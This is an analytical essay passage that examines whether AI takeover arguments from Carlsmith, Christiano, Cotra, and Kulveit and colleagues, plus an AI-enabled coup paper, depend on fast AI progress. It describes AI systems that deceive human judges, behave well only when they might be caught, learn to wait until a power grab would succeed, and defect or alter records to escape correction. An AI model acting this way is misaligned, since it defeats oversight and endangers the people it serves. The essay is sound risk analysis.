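Chan and colleagues cite *AI-enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on the danger of automating government functions. The paper is about how a small group could use AI to take control. A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, their refusal could no longer stop a coup.

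This route requires AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials, a government that installs them, and their obedience to the people planning the coup. None of these conditions depends on a growth model. A government could install the systems over ten years, and the danger would still come from whose orders they followed. Historical data can't show how many soldiers and officials AI could replace, so any estimate is a judgement, and the systems' obedience is an assumption.

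The loop matters if the group relies on having much better AI than everyone else. Estimating how large that advantage could grow within a few months requires a model of AI progress, such as Davidson and Houlden's simulation. A coup argument that used the simulation's results would also depend on Davidson and Houlden's guesses, most of all their guess about the initial speed-up.

A group might also gain exclusive access through politics. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that a company the government favoured could probably crush its rivals even if the rivals' AI systems were almost as capable. An official who could direct that company, or restrict its rivals' access to chips, would have an advantage regardless of how fast AI research was moving.

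## Takeover arguments that do not need a fast loop

Like the argument about coups, several well-known arguments about misaligned AI do not include the speed of AI research as a premise, but some still depend on it. Every takeover argument needs an explanation of why people fail to correct course between the first clear sign of danger and the point where they can no longer recover. A fast loop would explain this by shortening that interval. An argument does not need a fast loop if there are good reasons to expect a slow response or a late warning. Without such reasons, the claim that people will be too late depends on an undefended assumption that AI research will be fast.

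### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022, first circulated in 2021) sets out an argument of this kind in full. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. Carlsmith gives each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

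| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Does the speed of progress matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Only for the date |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | No |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Somewhat: rapid change makes behaviour harder to predict |
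| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes: slower progress leaves more time to learn from early failures |
| 5. Together, such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | Yes, most of all |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | No |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He doesn't assume a fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion, or a single system that dominates the rest. He points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, although no single human rules the world.

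The speed of progress still affects the risk of takeover. Carlsmith says that a trillion dollars of damage need not lead to the loss of all human power, especially if progress is slow. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the problem* guessed that three years of work on near-human systems, before they became obviously superintelligent, would make takeover about a third as likely. As an illustration, suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely and affect only premise 5. Carlsmith's 40% for that premise could then be the average of 60% for fast progress and 20% for slow, and his original total would be 7.7% if progress is fast and still 2.6% if it is slow.

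Carlsmith relies mainly on competition and the number of developers rather than on speed. A company or government that uses a risky system gets the profit or the military advantage, while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. Careful developers may also cut back on safety work to keep up with careless ones. Over time, more developers become able to build risky systems. If 20 of them each run an independent 5% risk of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is 64%.

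Carlsmith worries about systems that are useful and pass their tests, because he doesn't expect anyone to deploy one that obviously misbehaves. To show how hard these systems would be to refuse, he imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees that are more intelligent than people and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Even if everyone suspected that the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance, some people would use them to fight a pandemic or win a Senate race, and their rivals would then feel pressure to do the same.

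This pressure can last for decades, so it doesn't depend on a fast loop. But it doesn't always lead to disaster. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also gain from being first, yet regulation, legal liability and the market seem to have kept them from abandoning safety.

### Why warnings might not be enough

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of disagreements about AI risk, records the main objection, which is that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe the early signs, debate them and respond. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways people can catch, and calls such incidents "warning shots". He gives three reasons why warning shots may not be enough.

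- People may see the problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn only to avoid lies that they would detect.
- More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice. Warning shots could therefore become rarer even if the systems' aims haven't improved, and developers might think they had fixed the problem.
- Some developers may go ahead anyway, because they think the risk is small or the reward is worth it.

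Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions kept growing. The comparison best supports the third reason. It is weaker where an AI system does immediate damage that investigators can trace to its developer, because voters and courts respond more readily to such damage than to a slow rise in temperature. Carlsmith also gives counterexamples: some countries cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and people have largely refrained from human cloning although it might have been profitable.

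The break-in at Hugging Face fits his description of a warning shot, and it supports both sides. People discovered and investigated it, as the objection predicts, but more capable agents might have succeeded in altering the records.

Carlsmith's argument can therefore still hold without the fast loop, but it is weaker, because he lists rapid escalation, possibly through automated AI research, as a key way correction could fail. Without rapid escalation, his conclusion depends on the three reasons above.

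### Many systems that fail together

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that has used AI widely for years. He notes that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can train AI systems to reduce the number of reported crimes, which isn't the same as preventing crime. At first people notice the difference and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to check them too, and they gradually lose the ability to tell whether the measures still reflect what they want. They may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

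In the second half of the story, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as good behaviour brings them more influence. Then a war or a serious cyberattack disrupts some automated systems, and their failures disrupt others. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they have more to gain from the chaos. People can't recover because they depend on too many of these systems at once.

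The danger comes from failures that happen together. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of failing in a crisis, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the crisis triggers the same flaw in every system, the chance that all ten fail could be close to 10%. A shared flaw is more likely when companies build on the same few models.

Christiano says that a fast takeoff would make these problems worse, but that he is "scared even if we have several years". The scenario he describes would take some time, because companies and governments have to adopt AI widely before they can depend on it. If progress were fast enough, he expects the same basic problems would occur inside an AI lab instead. The final collapse may take only days, even if capabilities have grown gradually.

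The story gives two reasons to expect a late response. People who promptly fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to greatly reduce their dependence on AI. And by the time they want to withdraw the systems, they may be unable to. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this with delegating work to 100 billion employees, who could stop their employers from reversing the decision and mostly wouldn't want it reversed.

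Both reasons are plausible, but people can see their dependence on AI grow. Long before a crisis, a government could require power stations and hospitals to be able to run without AI. Christiano answers that this might be very expensive, and that countries which slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. His argument therefore depends on competition as much as Carlsmith's does. One commenter on the post adds that the ending requires AI systems to control military force that people can't overcome, and that the post's wording hides this.

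### An argument with the loop inside it

Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold, none of which is a fast loop. The assumptions are that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training with human feedback on many kinds of tasks is enough to produce such models, and that the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover.

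The first part of the argument concerns training and does not depend on how fast AI research goes. A company rewards its model when human judges approve of what it does. The judges sometimes make mistakes, so a model that deceives them when it can get away with it earns more reward than one that is always honest. Training therefore favours a model that understands what the judges want to see and behaves well whenever they could catch it misbehaving.

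Progress speeds up when the company puts the model to work. Huge numbers of copies take over the company's research, including research on AI and chips, and the resulting feedback loop packs decades of innovation into months. The staff can no longer follow what is happening, like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. At some point the copies can take control and protect their rewards from human interference. The fast-loop premise is therefore part of this story, and it explains why people lose control of events.

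Cotra says that she chose this rapid takeoff for simplicity and expects slower progress. She says in a footnote that she is "not convinced" a softer takeoff would be much safer, but she doesn't argue the point there. Elsewhere in the post, she calls the rapid takeoff significantly scarier because it leaves less time to develop safer training methods and experiment on weaker models. Both statements can be true if a slower takeoff is safer but still dangerous. To show that it is still dangerous, she would need a different explanation of how people lose control.

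Cotra partly fills this gap by assuming that companies never pause and never take more than basic precautions. Under those assumptions, they don't correct course however long they have. She makes the assumptions to find out what would happen, without claiming that companies will behave this way. Her conclusion is therefore conditional, and the argument leaves open how likely people are to respond.

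She also explains that if a company catches its model in an early attempt to seize power and punishes it, the model may learn to wait until an attempt would succeed. After ten such corrections over ten years, the model could have looked safer each time when it had only learned to wait longer.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also drops the assumption that AI systems seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to give people what they want. The paper compares this with states that rely on oil revenue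 and can ignore their citizens.

Each step benefits whoever takes it. A company that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that refuses to use AI in its army becomes weaker than its neighbours. Attempts to help can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

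The paper's argument doesn't depend on a jump in capability, but it does include claims about relative speed. Regulators may adapt more slowly than AI develops, and AI systems may work too fast for people to oversee. The second claim is about how fast the systems work, not how fast they improve. The first is a weaker form of the claim that people can't respond in time, and it is less convincing the longer the process takes. If labour's share of income fell by ten percentage points a year, it would disappear in six years, with one or two US presidential elections in that time. At two points a year, it would take 30 years, with at least seven elections.

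Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' paper for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. All of the paper's feedback loops make the problem worse. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. But companies already do this, and they don't always win. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and he doesn't conclude that opposition would make the transition safe.

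Loss of influence also has to be permanent to count as a takeover in the sense used here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separately requires that people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Citizens who lose their jobs can still vote or revolt, and those whose work is still needed can strike. The condition is most likely to hold once AI systems run the police and the army, because even mass protests may then no longer threaten the government. Handing over the police and the army would be a visible step at which people could still stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene today, though they know of no concrete plan that would work.

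### What a slow loop changes

The word "slow" can mislead in this debate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Bostrom used it for a transition lasting decades or centuries. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything a large economy has sustained. Someone who says that a slow takeoff would still be dangerous may therefore be describing a world in which parliaments struggle to keep up.

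If people instead have ten years between the first clear warning and the point of no return, each argument needs its own reason why they would still fail to prevent a takeover.

| Argument | What takes the place of speed | Why ten years might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Wide use and competition | Developers see the danger but expect rivals to go ahead |
| Christiano | Dependence on many systems that can fail together | People fix the small failures and never see a larger one until the last |
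| Cotra | Companies that race ahead with basic precautions | Punishing bad behaviour teaches systems to hide it |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual loss of economic and political leverage | No single event prompts people to act |

These reasons are much less certain than the calculation that a fast loop would leave people only weeks. Regulation or a treaty can limit competition, and ten years is long enough to negotiate a treaty. A slow loop also keeps the leader's advantage small, so a system that tries to seize power faces rivals of similar ability, some of which may be on people's side. But slower progress also gives more developers time to catch up, and each is another possible source of failure. The result is a lower chance of one decisive failure but a higher chance of many smaller ones, which is an improvement as long as the smaller ones don't all happen together.

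How much the extra time helps depends on what people can learn from it. If bad behaviour shows up in tests, ten years of testing and repair should make systems much safer. But if capable systems behave well whenever they might get caught, researchers could see good results for ten years and learn little about whether the systems are safe. Cotra points out that researchers would stop finding bad behaviour whether their methods had worked or their models had learned to pass the tests. Even then, more time would help if researchers used it to find ways of examining a system's aims that don't rely on its behaviour.
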